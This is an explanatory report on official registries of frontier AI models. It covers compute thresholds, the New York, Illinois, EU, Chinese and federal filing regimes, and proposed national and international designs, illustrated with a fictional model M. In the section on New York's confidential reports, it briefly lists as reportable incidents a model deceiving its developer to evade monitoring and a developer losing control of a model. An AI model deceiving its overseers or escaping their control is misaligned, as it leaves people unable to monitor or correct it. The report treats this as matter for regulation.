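# Centralized and federated registries for frontier AI models

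## What is a registry of frontier AI models?

A registry of frontier AI models is an official list of the most capable general-purpose AI models and the firms that build them. Rules determine which firms must file (the registrants), what they file, and who may read the entries. "Frontier" means among the most advanced of its time, and lawmakers usually decide which models qualify by the amount of computing used to train them.

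Governments keep similar lists of land, companies, cars, pesticides and medical devices. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) traces the practice to the early state's need to know who its taxpayers were. Officials drew maps that tied each plot of land to whoever owed tax on it, and the Qin dynasty in China imposed legal surnames in the 4th century BCE. Registration in this sense is a duty to identify a person, firm or product to a government agency before it can legally take part in a market.

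Registries of AI models are recent. Officials can buy a car and crash it, or take a medical device apart, but a frontier model usually runs on its developer's own computers, and universities cannot afford to build their own. Most of what governments know about these models is what the companies chose to disclose. In July 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that countries start by collecting basic facts about these models. The European Union now requires developers to notify it of their largest models, and New York will require a filing starting 1 January 2027.

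### What a registry does

Its plainest job is to name someone responsible. A company that registers names an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf, and a lawsuit or an enforcement action starts there. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, carry the idea over to AI, with entries that tie each model to a legal entity, an address and an emergency contact. (Hadfield is one of the authors here too. Much of the case for model registries comes from a small circle.)

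A registry also lets others check whether a model is registered. Hadfield and colleagues propose making it unlawful to use or deploy an unregistered model, so business customers would ask for proof of registration before buying. Employers already face penalties if they fail to check a worker's papers, as do banks that fail to check a company's, and the same pressure would drive customers away from unregistered developers without much work by the state. Hadfield adds that registration could then serve as an off-switch. If officials suspended a registration and every buyer's software checked the registry, perhaps each time it called the model, use would stop quickly. This would work best where the developer runs the model itself, because once a developer releases the weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves), anyone with a copy can go on running it.

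Enforcing other rules also depends on the registry, because officials cannot apply export controls, or a future safety rule, to a model they have never heard of. Hadfield and colleagues concede that most of those who comply will mean no harm. They argue that the registry still narrows the search, because a firm that evades such a light requirement gives the police a reason to investigate it. This argument is sound for firms with customers but much weaker for a group that trains a model in secret and never sells it, since no buyer will ever ask to see its registration.

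Filings from every developer would let officials compare firms and follow trends. If one firm reported a dangerous capability that its rivals had not yet tested for, officials could ask the rivals about it.

### How it differs from a licence, an incident database and a software tool

A licence determines who may do something. A doctor, for example, must meet a standard before treating anyone, and the state can withdraw the licence. Registration, as Hadfield proposes it, requires developers only to disclose information, without passing any test. One reason McKernon and colleagues give for keeping licensing and registration separate is that in 2024 the methods for testing AI safety were too immature to support a pass mark.

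A registry gives officials much of the power of a licensing authority if nobody may sell an unregistered model and officials can suspend a registration because a model looks dangerous. The body that runs a registry has started to license models once it can remove them for being unsafe, rather than only for a missing or false filing.

A registry of frontier AI models describes the models, while an incident database records events that might involve them, such as a theft of model weights or an injury. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps both for medical devices, with one system for the devices and their makers and another for reports of harm. The two are most useful together, when an incident report carries the same identifier as the registry entry.

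Software engineers also use "model registry" to mean a private database where a firm stores its trained models and compares versions, as the research group Convergence Analysis (2024) points out. The database has no legal standing, and the firm can change it at will.

### Training compute as the line for entry

A registry of every AI model would not be useful, so a frontier registry needs a rule for which models to include. Lawmakers have based that rule on training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps that computers carried out to train the model. Each step, such as multiplying two numbers, is called a floating-point operation. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in New York and California.

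The thresholds also have different legal effects. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities on a par with the most advanced models. This puts it in the class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can contest the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification, which the Commission then accepts or rejects. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

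New York law, published by the State Senate under the title *Definitions*, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts a finished model). Computing that a developer intends to use also counts, so a firm can become a "frontier developer" on the first day of a long training run. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million. California's statute, as published on the legal site CounselStack, uses the same computing threshold and the same way of counting.

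Compute is a practical measure because a developer can calculate it from its hardware and the length of the training run, it is roughly known before the model exists, and it correlates with capability. But it is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between the two changes over time. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight to nine months. At that pace, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model about two and a half years later with only 10^25 operations, and the new model would fall outside the American definition.

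The number of models above any fixed compute threshold keeps growing. In September 2024, no model was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. The first in the records of the research group Epoch AI was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious case and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Over time, a fixed threshold includes large models that are no longer at the frontier and excludes small ones that are. EU law requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when necessary.

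A registry that relies on training compute depends largely on what developers report, because outsiders can check the figures only roughly. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's scores on standard tests, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Using this and other methods, it found 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently place below that threshold.

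The threshold does not settle what one entry should describe. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it and at least fifty by 2024. In the EU, a firm that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the rules should cover large developers rather than individual models, in which case a registry would list firms.

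### What a record might hold

The table below lists the fields that appear in proposals, most of them from McKernon and colleagues. The last column gives the main reason a registrant might object to a field being published.

| Field | What the developer enters | Why it might want secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal and trade names, address, owners, contact persons | Little reason, apart from personal details |
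| Model | Family name, unique version name, release date, whether still on sale | Little reason after release |
| Openness | Licence terms; whether outsiders can obtain weights, data or code | None, usually |
| Size and compute | Number of parameters (adjustable values); operations used in training and later changes | Rivals could infer cost and method |
| Training data | Amount and type of data, possibly its sources | Competitive value; copyright claims |
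| Architecture | General type, number and kind of layers, unusual features | Rivals could copy the design |
| Hardware | General information on the chips and computing clusters | Commercial and security value |
| Security | Protection of weights and other key parts | Thieves could use it |
| Tests | Evaluations, results, known dangerous capabilities | Misuse; damage to reputation |
| Uses | Intended purposes, other uses found in testing | Little reason |
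| Monitoring | What the firm tracks after release, and what triggers a response | Misusers could avoid detection |

Few registries would need all of this. Hadfield would start with a model's size, data, tests, and known capabilities and risks. McKernon and colleagues would accept an error of 10 percent in reported compute and 5 percent in the amount of data.

The table also leans towards models on public sale, but some of the most capable models run only inside the firms that built them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers disclose four kinds of information about these models: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A registry that requires filing only before public release would miss such models until their developers release them, if they ever do.

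### Storing, writing and reading

Who stores a registry's records, who may write or correct them, and who may read them are three separate decisions. People debating registries often confuse these decisions by treating "centralized" as if it meant "secret" and "decentralized" as if it meant "open to all".

A registry can store filings centrally while leaving registrants to write them, as New York's does. Under the section that the New York State Senate publishes as *Large frontier developer disclosure*, an office in the state's financial services department holds the filings. Each developer writes its own and must renew it every two years, or sooner if something material changes. The public may read a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

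In a single registry, one body receives, stores and controls all the records, for one country or for many. Registrants supply the content, but that body decides what is added or changed. This design does not determine who may read the records.

In a federated registry, several bodies each keep their own records and exchange them under common rules. They need common identifiers, so that a code refers to the same model or firm in every registry that uses it. Each body corrects its own entries, and the members must agree on what to show one another. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which US states would exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

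A public ledger is open to everyone and designed so that outsiders can detect any change to a past entry. Corrections are added as new entries, and the old ones stay visible. A transparency log is a public ledger run by named operators, in which outsiders can verify mathematically that the operators have only added entries. An operator can keep a full record hidden and publish only a commitment, a short code computed from the record. Anyone who later receives the record can use the code to confirm that it has not changed.

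Real systems mix centralized and federated designs. In the EU, the Commission receives notifications centrally, and *Article 52* of the AI Act requires it to keep a public list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. But the detailed technical documentation stays with each developer until the AI Office asks for it. A federation could likewise publish its members' commitments on a shared ledger.

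### Four tests for comparing the designs

A registry is tamper-resistant if nobody, including hackers, registrants and the registry's own staff, can alter, delete or backdate an entry without others noticing. Tamper resistance does not ensure that an entry was accurate when filed.

Confidentiality means that sensitive details reach only the people entitled to them. McKernon and colleagues distinguish commercial secrets from hazardous information, such as training techniques that would help a careless group build a powerful model. A registry cannot leak information it never collects, and Hadfield and colleagues would leave the models themselves and their training data with the developers.

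Access means that people who need a record can read the part they need, in time to use it. A hospital that wants to buy a model needs to know that the model's registration is valid, while an inspector needs the test results. Access conflicts with confidentiality in any registry that relies on buyers to check registrations. Hadfield wants disclosures to be confidential to government, but buyers can verify a registration only if part of the registry is open to them. The usual compromise is tiered access, in which different groups see different parts of the same record.

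Capture is control of a registry or its rules by a party the registry should check. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists two dangers for the governance body it proposes: established firms might take it over, and the state might abuse the power to demand reports. Safeguards against one can worsen the other. For example, keeping industry staff out of a registry gives the government of the day more control over it.

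### A running example: model M

Model M is fictional. One firm, with annual revenue above $500 million, trained it with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it in New York, California and the European Union. The training run would occupy about 40,000 chips for 90 days if each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second. At a steady pace, it would reach the EU's compute threshold after three days and the American threshold after 30.

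M's training compute is thirty times one threshold and three times the other, so a 10 percent error in the firm's figures would not change its status. M is not unusually large, as Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train.

The same model would be listed differently in different jurisdictions. New York's public list will name the firm, while the EU's list names models, so a reader with only those two lists could not be sure that both entries concerned the same model.

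## What must frontier developers already register?

Several governments keep partial registries of frontier models, but none keeps a complete one. New York and Illinois will register large developers from January 2027. The European Union collects notifications about individual models, while China registers AI services that companies offer to the public. California receives safety reports from developers but does not register the developers themselves. The US federal government required reports on large training runs from late 2023 until January 2025 and now relies on voluntary cooperation.

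### New York registers developers

New York's rules come from the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

From that day, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. The duty is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, which the New York State Senate publishes online. The statement must give:

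- the developer's name and every other name it does business under
- the address of its main office and of each office in New York
- its owners
- three contacts, the first of whom answers questions from officials

A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only holders of 50 percent or more, so in many cases it would list nobody. The difference may exist because federal securities law already requires people who hold more than 5 percent of a listed company to report their stakes.

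None of these items identifies a model, so a developer with ten frontier models would file the same kind of statement as a developer with one. The developer must renew the statement early if ownership of "the frontier model" changes, even though the statement need not mention any model.

The state could close this gap without a new law. Section 1428 lets the office that runs the register decide what else the statement must contain. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text, also lets the office write regulations that add duties to report or publish information. The office could therefore ask each developer for a list of its models.

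The law does not settle whether the public list of developers should include their owners and addresses, so the office could publish or omit them.

A developer that does not file, or does not correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the smallest covered firm's revenue. The attorney general can also sue a large developer for not submitting a required document, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* counts the disclosure statement among these documents. If that reading is right, firms will worry more about a suit by the attorney general than about the daily penalty.

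The state also charges registered large frontier developers the whole cost of administering the act in "pro rata shares", but doesn't specify whether a firm's share depends on its revenue, its number of models or something else.

A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will run the register. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first appointment in September. DIGIT opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. EconoTimes (2026), in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, reported that the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act on 17 November and was still hiring for it.

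Nobody outside the state government can yet see who has registered. The portal requires a login and the state's announcement named no companies, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out. The public list should identify them some time after the deadline, although section 1428 sets no date for publishing it. A state spokesperson declined to explain what would happen to firms that do not register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

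### New York's confidential reports

DIGIT will also receive reports that the public cannot read. The main kind concerns a "critical safety incident". In New York this means one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
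- outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe

Under the first item, stealing a model's weights is not a reportable incident unless the thief has used them to hurt someone.

New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), section 1422 of the same law, requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning facts that make this a reasonable belief, whichever comes first. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries are the only information the state will regularly receive about models that a developer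 has not released.

Incident reports are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law. DIGIT may pass them to other government bodies at its discretion, and they remain exempt when it does. Narayan's proposal for sharing reports between states relies on this power. From 2028, DIGIT must also give the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. The law has no provision about publishing it.

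The exemption for the internal-use summaries has a drafting flaw. It covers reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, and section 1422 also requires the office to restrict access to the summaries. Neither exemption mentions the disclosure statement, so someone could request a developer's full filing, and the state would need some other legal ground to refuse.

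Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue, but only large ones must register. A young company that trains a very large model and earns $100 million a year could send DIGIT an incident report without being on its register. The reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, but it need not include the model's name. Developers will presumably give the name in the description, but an official looking for every incident involving one model would have to search the text of the reports.

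### Where New York's model information goes

New York requires developers to publish information about individual models, but the state does not collect it. Under the statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, a developer must publish a transparency report on its own website before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

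These are many of the fields a model registry would need. The developer can put them in a system card, the technical document that many firms publish with a new model. It does not have to send the state a copy.

A developer publishes its transparency reports on its own website, so it can edit or remove them, and section 1421 does not require it to keep earlier versions online. It may redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, as long as it describes the kind of material it removed and keeps the unredacted original for five years. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but an official who suspects that a firm quietly changed a report would still need a copy from someone who saved the original page.

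### Illinois and California

Illinois has a register much like New York's, and it starts on the same day, 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a single agency, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The wording follows New York's closely, including the 5 percent and five-year rules on owners, but developers renew the statement every year rather than every two. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the penalty for failing to file as $1,000 a day, the same as New York's.

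Illinois goes further than New York in checking what developers publish. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Illinois also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can check them more easily. This format would also make it much simpler to build a model registry from company websites.

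New York and Illinois define a frontier developer slightly differently. New York's definition counts computing that a firm intends to use, while Illinois's covers anyone who "initiates the training" of a frontier model and does not mention intent. A firm could argue that it has no frontier model in Illinois until its training run has passed 10^26 operations. The difference matters mainly to a newcomer on its first large run, since established firms already have such models.

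California's Senate Bill 53, the oldest of the three laws, does not require registration. The text of Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) groups California with the states that require disclosure statements, but its table comparing the three laws correctly lists California as "Not required." The official digest at the start of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out developers' duties, and registration is not one of them.

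California has a reporting system, run by its Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at risk. Large developers also send quarterly summaries of risks from internal use of their models. Both the incident reports and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The office can identify large developers from the summaries it receives, but it has no duty to keep a list of them, and if a firm never sent anything, no one could tell from the records that it was missing.

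| | New York | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year | None |
| First filing due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Does not apply |
| Receiving office | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Office of Emergency Services, for reports only |
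| Penalty for not registering | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid costs | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid costs | Does not apply |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Largest penalty in court | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Independent audit | No | Every year from 2028 | No |
| Model information | On the developer's website | On the developer's website, partly machine-readable | On the developer's website |

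### The European Union records models

Unlike the American state laws, the EU's AI Act makes the individual model the subject of the filing. Article 52, in the European Commission's published text as of 27 July 2026, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after "it becomes known that it will be met", if that is earlier. A developer that plans a training run far above 10^25 operations knows before the run begins that the model will meet the condition.

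The notification can be short, since it needs only information showing that the model meets the condition. For most models this would be a calculation of training compute, plus any arguments against classifying the model as "systemic risk".

If the Commission learns of a model that the developer should have notified, it can place the model in the class itself. It can also do so after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts that advises it on general-purpose models. The developer can ask for a review of such a designation after six months, but must give new reasons. The EU can therefore add a missing entry against the developer's wishes. New York can fine a firm for not filing, but section 1428 does not provide for the office to file on the firm's behalf.

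The penalties are also heavier. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained this power in August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply.

It is unclear whether the Commission has published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires. The article sets no date for the first version, and the Commission's page on the article links to guidelines for developers but not to a list. The article also does not specify what an entry must contain, so the Commission could list only model names or could add developers, dates and compute. Without an official list, outsiders depend on private estimates such as Epoch AI's count of 33 models above the threshold.

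The EU also has a database of high-risk AI systems, which people sometimes mistake for this register. These systems are products that companies use for purposes such as screening job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits. Providers enter each product's name, purpose, status and the countries where they sell it. Most entries are public, but those on policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the database in the Act.

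A frontier model does not qualify for this database just because it is powerful. If a recruitment company builds a screening tool on a frontier model, the company registers the tool. The required fields do not include the underlying model, so a search would not reliably find every high-risk product that depends on a given model.

### China records services

China's register has been operating for longer than the others and has a different purpose. Since March 2022, companies have had to file details of recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose what appears in a news feed, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. A company files within ten working days of starting the service and gives the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. It then receives a filing number, which it must display on its website or app.

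In August 2023, China extended these duties to generative AI in its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and complete a filing. The rules do not apply to models that firms or universities develop but do not offer to the public in mainland China, so the most capable internal models can stay outside the system.

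To file a new model, a company applies to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The branch reviews the application and passes it to the national office, which completes the filing. An app that only calls a model another company has already filed needs only to be registered with the provincial branch. China's public lists give each model's name, company, province and filing number, while New York will list only firms.

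In practice, this works more like a licence than a simple notice, though Chinese officials call it a filing. Companies wait for approval before they open a generative service to the public, and an early 2024 technical standard called for them to test their models against a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Much of the testing concerns political and other forbidden content. Fines under the algorithm rules are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000), but officials can also order a company to suspend its service, which would hurt the company far more.

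China's national list grew from 117 generative AI services in March 2024 to 302 at the end of that year, and later announcements have added more. Most would not count as frontier models under New York or EU rules. China bases the requirement on a service's influence on the public, not its training compute, so a regional bank's modest chatbot can need an entry while a huge model that a firm keeps to itself does not. The count therefore measures how many services have reached the market and is a poor guide to how many powerful models China has.

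### The federal government has no mandatory record

For a little over a year, the United States had something close to a confidential national registry of frontier models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop the largest models. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations, which New York, Illinois and California later adopted. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a lower threshold of 10^23 because they might be used to make pathogens.

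Companies had to report their training activities, their large computing clusters, the measures that protected their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. The reports went to officials, and the order did not create a public list.

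In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. The department had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Because the reporting requirement rested on a president's order, the next president could cancel it. New York's register rests on a statute, so ending it would take another act of the legislature, a federal law that overrides it or a court ruling.

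In June 2026, Trump signed an order on frontier AI safety that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. Officials may learn a great deal about the models companies submit, but the review is a weak basis for a registry. Companies are free not to take part, so officials cannot assume they have seen every model.

Federal rules could still replace some of the state filings. New York and Illinois can each accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as their own. In New York, a developer that takes this route must still send the state a copy of each report. It must also still register, because the provision covers only incident reports. For Illinois, the federal standard would also have to require independent audits. The Illinois provision refers to compliance with the whole act, so a developer might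 argue that it covers registration too.

### Where model M would appear

Suppose that the firm behind model M, the fictional example, starts the 90-day training run in February 2027.

Because the firm plans to sell M in Europe and knows from the start that the run will pass 10^25 operations, its two-week notification period is already running on the first day. It must notify the Commission by day 14 at the latest, 76 days before M is finished. No other mandatory filing in any of these places has to identify M before its release.

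In New York, the firm must already have a disclosure statement on file if it operates any older frontier model there. It does not have to add M to that statement when it starts training or releases the model, unless DIGIT has by then asked for model names. If M is the firm's first frontier model and the firm trains it elsewhere, the statement is due before M goes on sale in the state. In both cases, New York's public list will show the firm but not which model required it to file.

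On the day of release, the firm publishes on its website a transparency report that satisfies both New York's and California's requirements. This report will probably be the fullest public account of M. The firm writes it and decides what to redact.

| Record | What it would contain about M | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification | M's name and evidence of its compute | The Commission |
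| EU list of models with systemic risk | M's name, once the Commission publishes an entry | Everyone |
| EU database of high-risk systems | Nothing directly; perhaps products built on M | Mostly everyone |
| New York disclosure statement | Nothing; the firm, its owners and contacts | Officials, and possibly others on request |
| New York public list | Nothing; the firm's name | Everyone |
| Transparency report on the firm's website | Release date, uses, restrictions and risk summaries | Everyone, except for redacted parts |
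| Internal-use summaries in New York and California | Possible risks from M's use inside the firm | Officials |
| Chinese filings | Nothing, as the firm does not offer M there | Does not apply |
| Federal voluntary review | Whatever the firm chooses to submit | Officials |

If the firm also starts selling M in Illinois, it must file a second disclosure statement there, with nearly the same contents as New York's but a different renewal date.

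Suppose that M helps someone carry out a cyberattack in which a patient dies, and that this qualifies as a critical safety incident. The developer must report it to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. The reports go to separate offices, and the two states share no identifier for M or for the incident. New York officials could forward their report to California, but the law does not require them to. A hospital that buys access to M the following week could still find the firm properly registered on New York's list.

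## How would a single registry work?

A single national registry would put M's scattered records in one office, under one identifier. Hadfield and colleagues outlined such a registry in 2023, and McKernon and colleagues worked out the details a year later. Proposals for a single international registry are less detailed, and their supporters usually point to how states account for nuclear material.

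### The national design

Hadfield and colleagues would give the American registry to a secure office in a department that already does related work, such as Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. They thought existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might be enough to start with. But a registry meant to outlast one administration would need its own act of Congress, as the revocation of President Biden's reporting order shows.

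McKernon and colleagues would require developers to register a model before releasing it to the public. Some other industries require registration earlier, before clinical trials for drugs and before manufacture for pesticides. McKernon and colleagues prefer to wait because a developer can't report final compute or test results halfway through training, and because many versions never leave the laboratory. They acknowledge that a model could do harm before its release, for example if someone stole it or its developer lost control of it during testing. New York and California have already gone further by requiring summaries of the risks from internal use.

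A model would qualify by crossing any one of four lines:

- 10^26 operations of training compute
- 10^14 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data
- 10^12 parameters active while the model runs
- 10^23 operations, if the training data mainly concerned a dangerous field or if the model demonstrably makes it easier to enter one

The dangerous fields are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy and improve itself. McKernon and colleagues chose the numbers so that no model released before 2024 would qualify. The last threshold could now bring in many models, because a general-purpose model would cross it just by making cyberattacks easier.

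Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues rejected the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, arguing that they would put constant pressure on firms and reveal little more. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, instead calls for confidential quarterly filings to the federal government on how far AI is automating AI research, with material changes reported within four business days. Updates every six months are enough for details such as a firm's address or a model's size, but a newly discovered dangerous capability should be reported sooner.

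To limit paperwork, one entry could cover a family of similar models. The developer would file a full record for the most capable version and only the names of most others. A new version would need a full record if it exceeded the family's best by 20 percent in size, compute, training data or score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Any model released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family.

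Firms would be tempted to put everything they make into one family. To discourage this, all members of a family would have to share the same security requirements and the same degree of openness, and any later rule that one member triggered would apply to all of them. A firm could not, for example, add a small model with freely downloadable weights to a family of closed ones.

### Enforcement and secrecy

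McKernon and colleagues propose fining developers either a daily amount or a percentage of annual revenue. They cite the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4 percent, but don't choose a percentage themselves. At 4 percent, a firm with annual revenue of $500 million could pay $20 million, compared with $365,000 for a year of New York's daily penalties.

Under the proposal, checks by buyers are expected to do more than fines on developers to get models registered. Businesses would have to check that any model they use is registered, if it is large enough to need registration, or face fines themselves. This duty could start 6 to 12 months after the registry opened, to give businesses time to learn about it. Officials would not pursue members of the public for using an unregistered chatbot.

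Unlike fines on developers, this duty reaches models from abroad. A government may have no practical way to fine a foreign laboratory, but it can fine a local hospital group that runs the laboratory's model.

Only approved officials could read the registry's records, but the public could check whether a model was registered. Each model would have a unique identifier, and its developer would receive a digital certificate similar to those used by secure websites.

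If a yes-or-no lookup shows that a model isn't registered, the buyer can't tell whether the model is too small to need registration or its developer is breaking the law. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee in their contracts that a model is either registered or exempt. That would protect a buyer with a contract, but someone who downloads free weights usually has nobody to ask. The registry could partly fix this by also listing models it has examined and found exempt.

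### Model M's filing

In this example, the developer of model M finishes training in May 2027 and begins selling access on 1 July.

| Date | Event | What the firm files |
|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | Training ends and staff start using M | Nothing |
| By 30 June 2027 | Sales are about to begin | Full record of M |
| October 2027 | The firm releases a fine-tuned version, with 3.3 × 10^26 operations in total | The new version's name |
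| January 2028 | Six-month check | Confirmation or corrections |
| April 2028 | The firm releases a larger version, with 4 × 10^26 operations | Full record, in the same family |
| August 2029 | The firm releases another version | Full record, in a new family |

The full record would give officials far more information than New York's disclosure statement or the EU notification. It would include M's size, training data, general design, security and test results, all in a standard format. But it would arrive late. The firm must notify the European Commission of M in February, and the national registry might receive nothing until the end of June.

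The 20 percent rule also needs tightening. McKernon and colleagues compare each new version with the most capable earlier one, which the firm may have registered by name alone. Four successive increases of 19 percent would then double M's compute without a second full record, at least until the two-year limit. Comparing each version with the last one that has a full record would prevent this.

### Why the national level?

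McKernon and colleagues considered city, state, national and international registries. Local registries can start sooner and fit local law, but they cover less and have less power to enforce. International ones cover more but require many governments to agree. McKernon and colleagues concluded that a registry below the national level would struggle, because their design relies on large fines and a ban on using unregistered models.

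Events since 2024 partly support this reasoning. New York and Illinois acted before Congress, and their daily penalties are small. But New York's attorney general can sue for up to $3 million for a repeated violation, and either state could pass a law requiring local businesses to use registered models. A state with a large market can therefore do much of what McKernon and colleagues wanted a national government to do, though a federal law could override it.

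A registry needs a body that can pass binding rules and collect penalties, but that body doesn't have to be a national government. The EU's members have given it both powers, and the Commission can fine a developer 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Most international organisations don't have these powers.

The main limit of a national registry is that it will never receive a filing for a model that a laboratory trains and uses only in another country, even if the model could affect people everywhere.

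### Proposals for an international registry

Most proposals would leave registration to national governments. In September 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asks national authorities to commit to "model registration and disclosures", incident reports and emergency plans. An international body would make sure that states adopted these measures, but it would not necessarily hold the registration records.

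Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify their own government before starting a frontier training run. An International AI Agency would then set common standards, check individual firms and data centres against them, and share the benefits of AI with its members. Belfield would build the agency in stages, starting with joint testing and a network of national safety institutes and ending with trial inspections. Belfield also discusses an alternative that would certify whole countries, much as the UN's aviation body does, and leave them to inspect firms.

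The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A technical body would share information about the declared runs with the two leading governments.

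M would be illegal under this agreement, since its training run is 300 times the limit. M's computers would reach the level that requires approval in about four minutes and the limit in about seven hours. The registry would therefore hold records of fairly small models, and its main purpose would be to show that nobody was training large ones.

Developers' declarations can be partly verified if chips keep records that outsiders can trust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines such chips, suggests matching every publicly available model to a declared training run. A model without a match would point to a hidden run. This check would miss models that developers never release and training runs in data centres without these chips.

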